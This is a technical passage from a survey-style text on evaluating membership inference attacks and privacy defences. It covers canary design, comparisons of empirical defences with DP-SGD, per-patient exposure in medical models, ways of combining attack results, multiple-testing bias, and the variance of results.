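Testing on the 500 most exposed real pictures understates the risk to the most exposed one. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the results for those 500, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 63%, compared with 99.9% for the single most exposed picture, because only a few pictures are that exposed. Finding the 500 also took 20,000 models. A random 500 would give a TPR of about 4%, the same as the whole dataset.

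Pictures with random wrong labels worked much better. With only 64 models, their ROC curve closely followed that of the most exposed real picture. LiRA can easily detect whether such a picture was in the training data, because a model that has memorised a dog labelled "ship" gives that label a lot of confidence, while a model never trained on one gives it very little.

Training on some canaries must also not help the model classify the others. One picture of a boat on land is unusual, but 500 of them would teach the model that boats can be on land. It would then recognise such pictures whether or not it had trained on them, so each would be less exposed than a single one in the original data. Random wrong labels avoid this because they follow no pattern. For a similar reason, Aerni and colleagues left out adversarial examples, which auditors sometimes use as canaries. Training on many of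 them makes the model more likely to classify even unseen ones correctly.

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, worked out when canaries affect each other. In least-squares regression, adding a canary with features x₁ changes the loss on a second canary with features x₂ by

γ · x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂,

where K = XᵀX summarises the features of the other training records, and γ depends on the two canaries and the fitted model. If x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂ is zero, the first canary has no effect on the second. The last layer of a neural network is also linear, so the same rule suggests choosing canaries whose features in that layer are as unrelated as possible.

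Dagréou and colleagues' method, IBIS, starts with real training records. It estimates how much each record's presence changes its own attack score (self-influence) and how much it changes the scores of other records (cross-influence). It then adds records one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest ratio of self-influence to the largest cross-influence from the canaries already chosen. A record with a self-influence of 8 and a largest cross-influence of 2 has a ratio of 4, so it is chosen over a record with values of 10 and 5, whose ratio is 2. A second stage alters the chosen records to make them easier to detect and less related. IBIS was designed for audits that train only one model, where interference is most harmful. In those audits, it produced higher leakage estimates than earlier ways of making canaries.

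### Matching the canaries to the defence

The most exposed records under one defence may be safe under another. Aerni and colleagues therefore chose canaries separately for each of five empirical defences. Where possible, they tuned the defences for the most privacy at a test accuracy of at least 88%.

Mislabelled pictures work well as canaries for defences that train on the private labels in a fairly ordinary way, such as HAMP and RelaxLoss. HAMP trains the model to be less confident and hides its confidence scores. RelaxLoss tries to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely. The developer picks a target loss. If the average loss on a batch of training pictures is above the target, the model takes an ordinary training step. Otherwise, it takes a modified step meant to raise the loss. Because this rule controls the average over a batch, the model can still fit an individual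 picture closely. On mislabelled canaries, LiRA reached a TPR of 74.1% at 0.1% FPR.

Data-free distillation keeps the private pictures away from the released model. A teacher model trains on the private data. A generator then makes synthetic pictures, guided by statistics stored inside the teacher, and a student model learns to copy the teacher's confidences on those pictures. These last two steps alternate until the student is accurate enough to release. LiRA still identified 72.2% of mislabelled canaries at 0.1% FPR, although some earlier papers had argued that the method was private because the synthetic pictures did not look like the training pictures. The student was trained only on the synthetic pictures and the teacher's confidences on them, so the evidence of membership must have passed through those. Aerni and colleagues left the question of how this happens for later work.

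Mislabelled pictures are poor canaries for self-supervised models, which learn mostly from unlabelled pictures. When Aerni and colleagues tested two such models, SimCLR and MoCo, the models gave mislabelled canaries the label from their training data only 1.3% of the time, less than the 10% expected from random guessing. These models do memorise unusual pictures, so Aerni and colleagues instead used 500 shrunken ImageNet photographs as canaries, each from a different class to keep them unrelated. With their attack on the encoder, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 40.6% for SimCLR and 65.0% for MoCo, between 2.2 and 2.7 times as high as on ordinary pictures.

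Testing SELENA's most exposed records requires pairs of similar pictures. Its final model learns about each training picture only from models that did not train on it, so a mislabelled picture leaks mainly through its neighbours. Mislabelled pictures alone gave a TPR of just 13.8%, so Aerni and colleagues expected more leakage from mislabelled pictures with a near-duplicate in the training data.

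To test this, they duplicated 250 pictures and mislabelled one of each pair. The TPR on the mislabelled pictures rose to 52.7%. It could not have gone much higher, because each copy was in the training data only half the time, and without the copy the leak mostly disappears. When they mislabelled both pictures and always included the copy, the TPR reached 99.7%. This second test is less realistic, since they found no pair in CIFAR-10 with both labels wrong.

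The table compares the usual evaluation with the one that uses canaries and adapted attacks.

| Defence | Canaries | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary pictures and standard LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries and adapted attack | Test accuracy with canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Mislabelled | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet pictures | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| SELENA | Mislabelled near-duplicates | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
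| MoCo | ImageNet pictures | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Data-free distillation | Mislabelled | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| RelaxLoss | Mislabelled | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| No defence | Mislabelled | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The order of the defences changed almost completely. Data-free distillation looked the most private on ordinary pictures but was second worst on canaries. SELENA moved up from last of the six to third. For SELENA, RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, the attack was LiRA both times, so the whole increase came from testing different records. For the other three, part of the increase came from a better attack.

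The new order is also provisional. Each figure is for the best canaries that Aerni and colleagues found for that defence, and they know of no systematic way to find the best ones. A better canary, for instance, could move HAMP down the table. Their tests also used only CIFAR-10.

### Comparing with DP-SGD at the same accuracy

A leaky defence might still be worth using if no other defence kept the model as accurate. Developers of empirical defences usually argue this by comparing them with DP-SGD, but the comparison is often unfair. None of the original evaluations of these five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because they used older versions of DP-SGD or added enough noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

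Aerni and colleagues treated DP-SGD as another empirical defence. They cut the noise until the model was accurate enough and ignored its formal privacy guarantee. They also used newer techniques, such as training on eight altered copies of each picture and releasing a running average of the model's weights. They then attacked the models with LiRA, using mislabelled pictures, ImageNet pictures and uniform images as canaries, and reported the highest TPR among the three canary types.

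| DP-SGD version | Test accuracy | Proven ε | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary pictures | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy | 88.3% | about 3,558 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| High accuracy | 91.1% | about 180 million | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Very high accuracy | 91.8% | about 1.1 billion | 4.8% | 63.2% |

An ε of 3,558 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee in practice. Yet the medium version leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the empirical defences, and was slightly more accurate. The high-accuracy version leaked less than HAMP, RelaxLoss and both self-supervised models, and was more accurate than all of them.

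DP-SGD lost its lead at the highest accuracies. SELENA was more accurate and leaked less than the third version of DP-SGD, but it still exposed more than half of the canaries, which is not safe. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no method can do well at these accuracies without extra public data. They cite Vitaly Feldman's proof that a model must memorise some labels to predict as well as possible on data with many rare cases.

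The DP-SGD figures depend on the attacks used just as much as the others do, because with such a large ε the guarantee doesn't rule out a much stronger attack. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model, and they can't explain why so little noise protects so well. Still, a new empirical defence should have to beat a DP-SGD model tuned to the same accuracy, with canaries chosen separately for each.

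### Are canaries more exposed than real people?

Canaries are artificial, so a defence could expose them without exposing any real person. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) note that real records may be either more or less vulnerable than the canaries. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), which studies leaks from synthetic data, adds that canaries can improve an attack's score without explaining why natural records leak.

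The result also depends on how carefully the canaries are designed. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that optimised canaries revealed much more leakage than records sampled from the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested canaries that appeared only once in a language model's training. Those marked with Gaussian noise leaked more than those built around a rare token, while a standard loss attack on ordinary text detected no leakage.

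Aerni and colleagues partly address this problem with canaries that imitate faults in real data. They avoided the deliberately hostile records that auditors use to test differential privacy, because empirical defences aim only at realistic threats. CIFAR-10 contains mislabelled pictures and near-duplicates with different labels, including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembles another bird. On undefended models, the mislabelled canaries were about as exposed as the most exposed real picture.

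But they made that last comparison only on undefended models. Nobody has trained thousands of models with data-free distillation to find the real picture that this defence exposes most, so the 72.2% describes what would happen to mislabelled pictures. How much that figure matters for another dataset depends on whether the dataset contains similar errors.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) show that real people can be this exposed. They used no canaries. They trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency department records, using a random half of the patients each time. In every dataset, attacks on a few patients were highly successful, although average success over all records was close to guessing. Measuring the average at a very low FPR did not reveal these patients'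 exposure either.

Sceptics such as Jebreel and colleagues object that most published attacks target badly overfitted models, though they accept that some records may stay vulnerable in well-fitted ones. This objection applies less to the work of Knolle and colleagues, who took steps to prevent overfitting and whose models' diagnostic accuracy was within a few percentage points of published results.

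Larger models exposed many more people. On a set of skin photographs, no patient had a record-level AUC of 0.95 or more with a small network. About one in 10,000 did with a somewhat larger network, and one in 1,000 and one in 10 did with the two vision transformers (a newer type of image model). The dataset doesn't identify patients, so Knolle and colleagues treated each photograph as a separate person. Rare groups were often over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the mammogram data, findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in that 1% as in the whole dataset.

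### Measuring each record with a few hundred models

Knolle and colleagues needed only 200 models per dataset because they assumed that each record's scores follow two bell curves, as LiRA does. If the scores have mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in in models trained with the record, and μ_out and σ_out in models trained without it, then

record-level AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

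where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For means of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the AUC is Φ(2.12), or about 0.98.

When a patient had several records, Knolle and colleagues used the highest AUC among them, since detecting one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data. Having several records can also weaken a formal privacy guarantee. With DP-SGD at ε = 1 for each record, some patients' AUCs exceeded the guarantee's limit for a single record. Fully protecting these patients would require a guarantee that covers all their records together.

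A high AUC does not guarantee near-certain detection at a low FPR. In the example with an AUC of 0.98, the TPR at 0.1% FPR would be about 46%. Jälkö and colleagues consider the AUC a good measure of a person's overall risk but warn that it may miss leaks that happen only rarely. The AUC is much easier to estimate than the TPR at a low FPR, which depends on the extreme tail of the scores.

They also found that this kind of estimate tends to be too high. Evaluators usually draw every model's training data from the same fixed pool. Two random halves of a pool have many records in common, so the models vary less than they would with fresh data, and the bell curves come out too narrow. If each training set has N records from a pool of N₊, the estimated variance is too small by a factor of roughly

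f = 1 − N/N₊.

When models train on half the pool, f is 0.5, and dividing each standard deviation by √0.5 lowers the AUC in the example from 0.98 to 0.93. The highest scores in the hospital study may need a similar correction. But this simple correction can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which doesn't depend on the pool. On a set of census records, it made the average AUC too low when the training sets were a large part of the pool. An evaluator can separate the two sources of variation by training models with two different values of N/N₊, but this requires many more models.

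*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) uses the simple correction when calculating attack accuracy. It also calculates a lower confidence limit for each record's AUC, 1.96 standard errors below the estimate. This is a sensible precaution when looking for the most exposed person, because the highest of many thousands of estimates is likely to be high partly by luck.

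### Finding exposed records without retraining

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate which records are most exposed from a single trained model. They start with linear regression, where they can calculate how much training on a record lowers the model's loss on it. For a large dataset, the expected reduction is approximately

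2ε²h / (n − p).

Here ε is the record's error under the true relationship (not the privacy parameter), h is its leverage (how unusual its features are), n is the number of records and p is the number of features. A record is therefore most exposed when it is unusual and hard to predict. The reduction quadruples when the error doubles and roughly halves when the amount of data doubles.

For a neural network, they apply the same idea to the last layer. When there are two classes, the score is

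h · (y − p̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where y is the correct label, 0 or 1, and p̂ is the model's predicted probability of label 1. For a record with y = 1, a prediction of 0.5 gives a score of h, and a prediction of 0.9 gives about 0.11h. With the same leverage, the first record is nine times as exposed. A second version of the score also divides by 1 − h, which makes it more accurate for very unusual records.

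To test the scores, Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 shadow models for each dataset and used LiRA to find the 1% of records that were most exposed. They checked what share of these records were in the top 5% by their own score. A random choice would find 5% of them. The table gives the results for the second version.

| Data and model | Found by training loss alone | Found by the new score |
|---|---|---|
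| Blood cell pictures, pretrained vision transformer | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Film reviews, fully fine-tuned BERT | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT with only the last layer trained | 10.7% | 8.2% |

Calculating the scores was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models. But on CIFAR-100 the score missed almost two-thirds of the most exposed records, so it cannot show that a particular person's record is safe. It also predicts LiRA's results better than those of other attacks. The derivation assumes that the model was trained only to minimise its average loss. Defences such as SELENA and RelaxLoss work differently, so the score could miss the records that a defence newly exposes.

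The score is most useful for choosing real records to test. An evaluator can calculate it for the whole dataset, pick a few hundred high-scoring records that are unlike one another, and include each in the training data of half the models, as with canaries. Reporting each record's AUC separately avoids the averaging that lowered the figure for the top 500 CIFAR-10 pictures to 63%. Deleting the exposed records would not solve the problem, because doing so often exposes others, which Carlini and colleagues call the privacy onion effect.

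Canaries can also be made to look natural. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, says that canaries very unlike the rest of the data often give the strongest signal, but that natural ones are less likely to make the model worse. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), a language model writes canaries that resemble the emails in the training data, and raising its sampling temperature, which controls randomness, makes them stranger. At very high temperatures they become random strings of tokens. If only the strangest canaries leak, the evaluator has found a weakness in the defence but has not yet shown that this weakness exposes a real person.

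## Combining the attacks' results into one figure

Once a suite has run, the evaluator has a score from every attack for every record, but readers usually want a single number. The table lists five ways to summarise the results, each of which measures something different.

| Summary | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full table of results | Which attacks work against this defence? | Gives no overall figure |
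| Highest TPR at a fixed FPR | How much does the strongest attack expose? | Ignores members that only other attacks find |
| Union of flagged records | How many members can at least one attack flag? | False alarms add up |
| Vote | How many members do most attacks agree on? | Discards members that only one attack finds |
| Model trained on all the scores | How much can an attacker learn from the scores together? | Needs known members and can overfit |

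An evaluator should always publish the full table, since it shows which attacks failed and lets readers check the other summaries. It can't be the only summary, because a large table is hard to interpret. A complete table for *SoK* (2023), a benchmark of 15 attacks in 588 scenarios, would have 8,820 results for each measure.

The highest TPR is the natural headline figure for a defence, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Auditors of differential privacy reason the same way. Each attack gives a lower bound on the true ε, so the auditor looks for the attack with the highest bound, as *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) explains.

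A vote across different attacks is a poor test of a defence. If four attacks use a model's confidences and a fifth uses only its labels, a defence that masks confidences defeats the first four. The fifth attack still works, but the other four outvote it. A vote makes more sense when a false accusation would do serious harm. The result still depends on how readily each attack flags records as members, and *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) warns that every attack in a vote needs a carefully chosen threshold.

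### Counting a union's false alarms

The union seems to suit a suite best, because different attacks can find different members. But it also collects every attack's false alarms. Suppose four attacks each have an FPR of 0.1% on 10,000 non-members, so each flags ten of them. If they all flag the same ten, the union's FPR is 0.1%. If they flag 40 different non-members, it is 0.4%. If their false alarms are independent, it is

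1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.3994%,

which is almost the maximum.

Comparing the union's TPR with a single attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR is therefore unfair. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 100 | 10 | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Union of four attacks | 220 | 36 | 2.20% | 0.36% |
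| Best single attack, looser threshold | 200 | 36 | 2.00% | 0.36% |
| Union, stricter thresholds | 115 | 10 | 1.15% | 0.10% |

At 0.1% FPR, the union raises the leakage from 1% to 1.15%. The apparent increase to 2.2% comes with more false alarms, and the best single attack could have reached 2% with the same number of them.

An evaluator can find the right thresholds in three steps:

1. For each attack, replace every record's score with the share of non-members that score at least as high. A share of 0.02% means that only two in 10,000 non-members look as much like members as this record does.
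2. Give each record the smallest of its shares across the attacks.
3. Flag the records with the smallest values, and set the cut-off so that the union flags 0.1% of non-members.

Setting each of the four attacks to an FPR of 0.025% would also keep the union's FPR at or below 0.1%, but this is stricter than necessary when the attacks share false alarms.

After this correction, the union can have a lower TPR than its best single attack. An attack that does no better than chance still adds false positives, so the useful attacks need stricter thresholds to keep the union's false positive rate within the limit. The evaluator should therefore report both the union's TPR and the highest single-attack TPR.

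### Averaging the scores or training a model on them

A union uses only the most suspicious score for each record. An average can also pick up a record that every attack scores as slightly suspicious, but including a weak attack can make the average less accurate. *Curation Leaks* (2026), which studies leaks from the way developers select training data, combined LiRA with an attack based on nearest neighbours. None of the weightings tested beat the nearest-neighbour attack alone, because LiRA was much weaker in that setting. This was despite a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two sets of scores, which suggested that they might complement each other. A low correlation is not enough to make two attacks worth combining, since even random numbers are uncorrelated with an attack's scores, and they carry no information about membership.

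An evaluator can train a model to combine the scores instead of choosing the weights by hand. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, entered in a privacy challenge run by NIST, the US standards institute. The target models predicted the seed colour of soybean plants from their genes. Seven attack classifiers each estimated the probability that a record was a member. A final model, built from many small decision trees, combined these estimates with the target model's loss.

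The detailed comparison used one target model, with 13 members and 103 non-members, and a simplified version of LiRA without shadow models. The table shows how many members each attack flagged with at most one false alarm, an FPR of about 1%.

| Target model | Model trained on all the scores | Simplified LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 200 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
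| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The combined attack found leakage at ε = 200 that the simplified LiRA missed, but its lead was only four plants. With no defence, it found only half as many members as the simplified LiRA, so adding signals can weaken an attack when one signal is already very good. In the challenge's blind test on 73 records, the combined attack's lead over the next-best entry at ε = 200 was not statistically significant.

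Some of the lead could also come from how the final model was trained. De Carvalho Bertoli rightly scored each record with a version of the final model that had not been trained on it. But the seven classifiers that fed the final model had apparently already been trained on all 13 members, labelled as members.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by using a shared set of shadow models. The evaluator trains the combining model on the attacks' scores from some of the shadow models, whose members are known, and then applies it unchanged to the target model. The combined result belongs in the full table as one more attack.

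### Wang and colleagues' three ensembles

Wang and colleagues combined the results of LiRA, Attack R, difficulty calibration and loss trajectory at two levels. They first merged the six instances of each attack, using one of three rules:

- **Stability:** flag a record only if all six instances flag it.
- **Coverage:** flag a record if any instance flags it.
- **Majority:** flag a record if more than half of the instances flag it, which here means at least four.

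They then took the union across the four attacks. Voting happens only among instances of the same attack, so the union keeps members that only one attack finds.

Requiring agreement removes false alarms, so each instance can use a looser threshold and find more members while the ensemble stays at 0.1% FPR. If six instances each had a 10% FPR and their mistakes were independent, all six would flag a given non-member only one time in a million. Instances that attack the same model share some mistakes, so the real reduction is smaller, but it still allows the looser thresholds.

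To make a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues set every instance to the same FPR, tried 100 different values, and measured the ensemble's own TPR and FPR each time. The figures below are TPRs at 0.1% FPR, and they therefore account for the false alarms of all 24 instances.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single instance | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Best single attack, six instances merged | 2.2% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
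| Coverage ensemble | 2.5% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Majority ensemble | 5.6% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Stability ensemble | 5.0% | 28.0% | 0.9% |

The best ensemble raised the TPR of the best single instance from 0.010 to 0.056 on CIFAR-10, from 0.042 to 0.280 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.008 to 0.014 on CINIC-10. The second row shows that some of this gain came from repeating one attack. On CINIC-10, merging six instances of the loss trajectory attack raised the TPR almost as much as merging all 24 instances. On the other two datasets, combining different attacks more than doubled the TPR reached by repeating one attack.

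No rule was best in every experiment. The stability ensemble was best on CIFAR-100 but barely better than a single instance on CINIC-10. The coverage ensemble can do worse than a single instance because it collects false alarms at both levels. On CIFAR-10 with a different network (a WideResNet), its TPR was 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for the best single instance and 3.4% for the stability ensemble. The majority rule is the safest default of the three for image classifiers.

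### What the ensembles cost

Wang and colleagues timed the attacks on one graphics processor (GPU). A LiRA instance with 20 shadow models took 580 minutes, including about 540 to train the shadow models. Attack R used the same models, so it added almost no time. Loss trajectory took 17 minutes and difficulty calibration took 5. Running one instance of each of the four attacks therefore took about ten hours, roughly 90% of it spent training shadow models.

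Six instances of each attack took about 3,500 minutes, but on CIFAR-10, an ensemble with three instances of each reached the same TPR of about 5% in 1,700 minutes. Adding attacks helped more reliably than adding instances, which sometimes made the coverage ensemble worse. Wang and colleagues suggest trying different combinations on held-out data to find one that suits the budget.

They did not report how a single, stronger LiRA attack would perform using all 120 shadow models that six instances of 20 require. Pollock and colleagues' LiRA found more members as they added shadow models, which suggests that this comparison matters. Until someone makes it, it is unclear how much of the ensembles' advantage comes from combining attacks and how much from training more models. An evaluator who already has a large shared set of shadow models can run LiRA on the whole set, then add the attacks that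 need less compute.

### Thresholds set with the true labels

Wang and colleagues set each instance's threshold using the true membership labels of the records they were evaluating, an approach Chen and colleagues call audit mode. This gives each instance almost exactly the intended false positive rate.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues measured how LiRA performs when its threshold is set without true membership labels. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001% on CIFAR-10 models with 25,000 non-members each. That target allows only 0.25 false positives per model, so a threshold set with the true labels must lie above every non-member's score, and precision is 100% by construction. They then set each model's threshold to the median of the thresholds for the other 255 models. On models trained to limit overfitting, the average TPR fell only slightly, from 0.25% to 0.22%. But the average FPR was 0.033%,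 33 times the target, and it varied greatly between models. If one record in ten were a member, average precision would be 91%.

Using one variance estimate for all records kept the average FPR at 0.002%, so part of the problem came from the version of LiRA that didn't do this. Still, an outsider running one of Wang and colleagues' ensembles would have to set 24 thresholds, any of which could let through too many non-members. The published TPRs are for an auditor who has the labels, so they don't show how many members an outsider could detect while reliably keeping the FPR at 0.1%.

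Comparing ensembles with single instances is fairer, because both used the labels. But the labels also show which of the three rules did best on each dataset. Using the majority rule on every dataset would leave the CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 gains unchanged and lower the CIFAR-100 gain from 28.0% to 20.8%.

Fitting thresholds to the test records can also make a union's measured FPR too low. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 attack instances and sets each one's threshold just above the highest score it gives any of 10,000 non-members. The union then has no false alarms on those records. But each instance would, on average, wrongly flag about one in 10,000 new non-members, so the union's true FPR could be as high as 0.2%.

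One of Wang and colleagues' results needs a further check. They trained shadow models on CIFAR-10 images and attacked a model trained on ImageNet images. Each attack alone had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, yet the ensembles reached 0.78 to 0.80. Combining weak signals can help, but it would not normally produce such a large gain from attacks this weak. If the whole procedure were repeated with shuffled membership labels, the AUC should fall to 0.5. A higher value would suggest that the procedure itself creates some of the gain.

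To get a figure that also applies to an outsider, the evaluator should choose the combining rule and all the thresholds on shadow models, apply them unchanged to the target model, and report the FPR measured on that model.

### The bias from picking the best attack

Reporting the highest TPR creates a bias of its own, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be high partly by luck. Suppose an evaluator runs five useless attacks on 1,000 members, each with a threshold fixed in advance at 0.1% FPR. Each attack flags one member on average. The number of hits approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that a given attack flags three or more is

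1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8%.

If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%.

In about a third of such evaluations, the best attack would therefore seem to detect members at no less than three times the rate of guessing, although nothing had leaked. With 20 useless attacks instead of five, the chance of this is 81%. Real attacks on the same model tend to flag some of the same records, which reduces the bias. If all five always flagged identical records, the chance would stay at 8%, as with a single attack.

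Setting the thresholds on the test records makes the problem worse. Suppose each threshold equals the highest score among 1,000 non-members in the same test. A useless attack still flags one member on average, but the threshold now also varies by chance. The attack flags at least three members whenever the three highest-scoring records are all members, which happens one time in eight. With five independent attacks, the chance that at least one flags three or more members rises to 49%.

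The bias is smaller in a larger test. With 25,000 members, a useless attack would flag about 25 and would almost never flag 75 by luck. The bias is most dangerous when the claim depends on only a few records, as it often does at a low FPR.

Any choice made after seeing the results, such as the attack settings, combining rule or measure, adds to the bias. Chen and colleagues report three measures: balanced accuracy, TPR at a low FPR, and the share of non-members correctly identified when the attack misses very few members. The last suits a copyright owner who would rather check some false alarms than overlook a copied work. An evaluator who computes all three should choose the headline figure before seeing the results.

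### Choosing on some models and measuring on others

The most dependable remedy is to choose the attack on one set of models and measure it on another. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, did this when they tested a training method whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21. They worked in three stages:

1. They took 25 pictures of handwritten digits, gave each a wrong label, and trained 1,000 models with each one added to the training data. They compared these with 1,000 models trained on the original data and kept the picture that gave the highest estimate of ε.
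2. They trained 2,000 more models, half of them with the chosen picture, and used them to find the best loss threshold.
3. They discarded all of these models and trained 200,000 new ones, half with the picture and half without. The attack detected the picture in 4,922 of the models trained with it and wrongly reported it in 174 of the others.

These counts imply an ε above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. A programming error caused this by making the added noise too small. None of the final models had influenced the choice of picture or threshold, so luck in the first two stages could not inflate the result. Tramèr and colleagues calculated that 1,000 models, far fewer than the final stage used, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence.

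An evaluator with 64 models that are slow to train can split them instead of training more. They run every attack with half of the models as targets, choose the best attack or combination, and report its TPR on the other half. The final estimate will be less precise because it uses fewer scores. If both halves use the same canaries, the result also applies only to those canaries, and a claim about new records would require splitting the records too.

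### Correcting for the number of attacks

When there are too few models to split, the evaluator can require stronger evidence from each attack. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable chance of a false finding by the number of attacks. In the example with fixed thresholds, a single attack needs four hits among 1,000 members to keep that chance below 5%. With five attacks, the limit for each is 1%, which takes five hits.

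The same rule applies to confidence limits. If an evaluator reports the highest lower limit from five attacks and wants 95% confidence in it, each limit needs 99% confidence. A 95% limit is reliable for one attack chosen in advance, but the highest of five such limits is more likely to be too high.

The Bonferroni correction remains valid when attacks make the same mistakes, although it is then stricter than necessary. Many less strict corrections assume that the results are independent or related only in certain ways. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that such assumptions are hard to guarantee when an attack tests many records at once. A similar problem arises when several attacks target the same model.

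A simulation can account for the overlap. The evaluator runs the entire suite on a model trained on none of the test records, labels half of the records "members" at random, and notes the highest TPR. Repeating this with new random labels shows how high the best attack's TPR gets when there is no leakage. AI-SDC's *Worst Case Attack*, which documents an attack in the SACRO-ML toolkit, describes a simpler baseline in which the program can also run the attack on artificial predictions. By default it does this only once, which is not enough to show how much the result varies by chance.

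The number of attacks also matters when comparing defences. If one developer reports the best of 15 attacks and another the best of three, the first defence may look leakier only because its developer tested it more thoroughly. In a fair comparison, evaluators run the same general attacks on every defence, put similar effort into adapting an attack to each, and use fresh models to measure the best result for each.

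## Repeating the evaluation and measuring how much the results vary

Every figure in an evaluation depends partly on chance, because training a neural network and building most attacks both involve random numbers. Two evaluators who follow the same procedure will therefore get different TPRs. If one defence has a TPR of 2% and another has 3%, the difference means little until the evaluator knows how much the TPR varies between tests of the same defence.

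Privacy risk is statistical, so estimating it takes repeated observations. Jälkö and colleagues list this among the main reasons the risk is hard to measure. There are several ways to repeat an evaluation, and the one that takes the least compute can miss the largest sources of variation.

### What each kind of repetition captures

Chance enters an evaluation at five points:

- **Data split:** which records the target model trains on and which serve as non-members.
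- **Target training:** the initial weights, the order of the training batches and any noise that the defence adds.
- **Shadow training:** the same choices for every shadow model, including which records it trains on.
- **Attack training:** the initial weights and batches of the attack's own classifier, if it has one.
- **Query augmentation:** any random changes that the attack makes to a record before querying the model. LiRA's 18 flipped and shifted copies are always the same, so they add no variation. A defence that randomises its answers, as HAMP does, adds some here too.

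The fastest way to repeat the evaluation is to resample the test records, usually with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws records at random from those already scored, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They recalculate the TPR or AUC on the new set, repeat the whole process perhaps 1,000 times, and measure how much the result varies. This takes seconds because no model has to be retrained.

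To rebuild the attack, the evaluator trains new shadow models and attack classifiers and runs them against the same target model. To retrain the target, the evaluator uses the same members with a new seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices). For a full trial, the evaluator draws a new split, trains a new target with the complete defence and builds a new attack.

| Source of variation | Resampling the test records | Rebuilding the attack | Retraining the target | Full trial |
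|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test records | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Data split | No | No | No | Yes |
| Target training | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow training | No | Yes | Only with a new attack | Yes |
| Attack training | No | Yes | Only with a new attack | Yes |
| Random query augmentation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right choice depends on the claim. A hospital about to release a particular model needs to know how much that model leaks, so it should rebuild the attack while keeping the target model fixed. Someone who claims that a defence works is making a claim about models that haven't been trained yet, so they need full trials.

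### Rebuilding the attack against one target

The comparison of seven attacks by Wang and colleagues also shows how much a single attack varies. They ran six instances of each attack with the same target model and the same data for training shadow models, changing only the seed. They defined an attack's consistency as the average Jaccard index over every pair of its instances. At a 10% FPR, consistency averaged below 0.4 for every attack except the loss attack, which involves no randomness.

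If two instances flag equally many members and share a fraction s of them, their Jaccard index is s / (2 − s). An index of 0.4 therefore means that each instance shares 57% of the members it flags with the other. Two people who ran the same attack on the same model would disagree about the remaining 43%, although some of these would be lucky hits, which are common at a 10% FPR.

To find the cause of the inconsistency, Wang and colleagues gave the shadow models the same initial weights in every instance. Consistency changed by no more than 0.05, so they concluded that the main causes were randomly shuffling the data and randomly splitting it into shadow members and non-members.

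They then kept the shadow models fixed and retrained only the attack classifiers. Consistency rose by just 8% to 12%, which they took as a sign that attack training matters less than shadow training. The opposite seems true for attacks that use a classifier, because fixing the shadow models should have brought consistency close to 1 if they had caused most of the disagreement. An evaluator should therefore change the seeds for both the shadow models and the attack classifiers. Using more shadow models increased agreement between instances only slightly.

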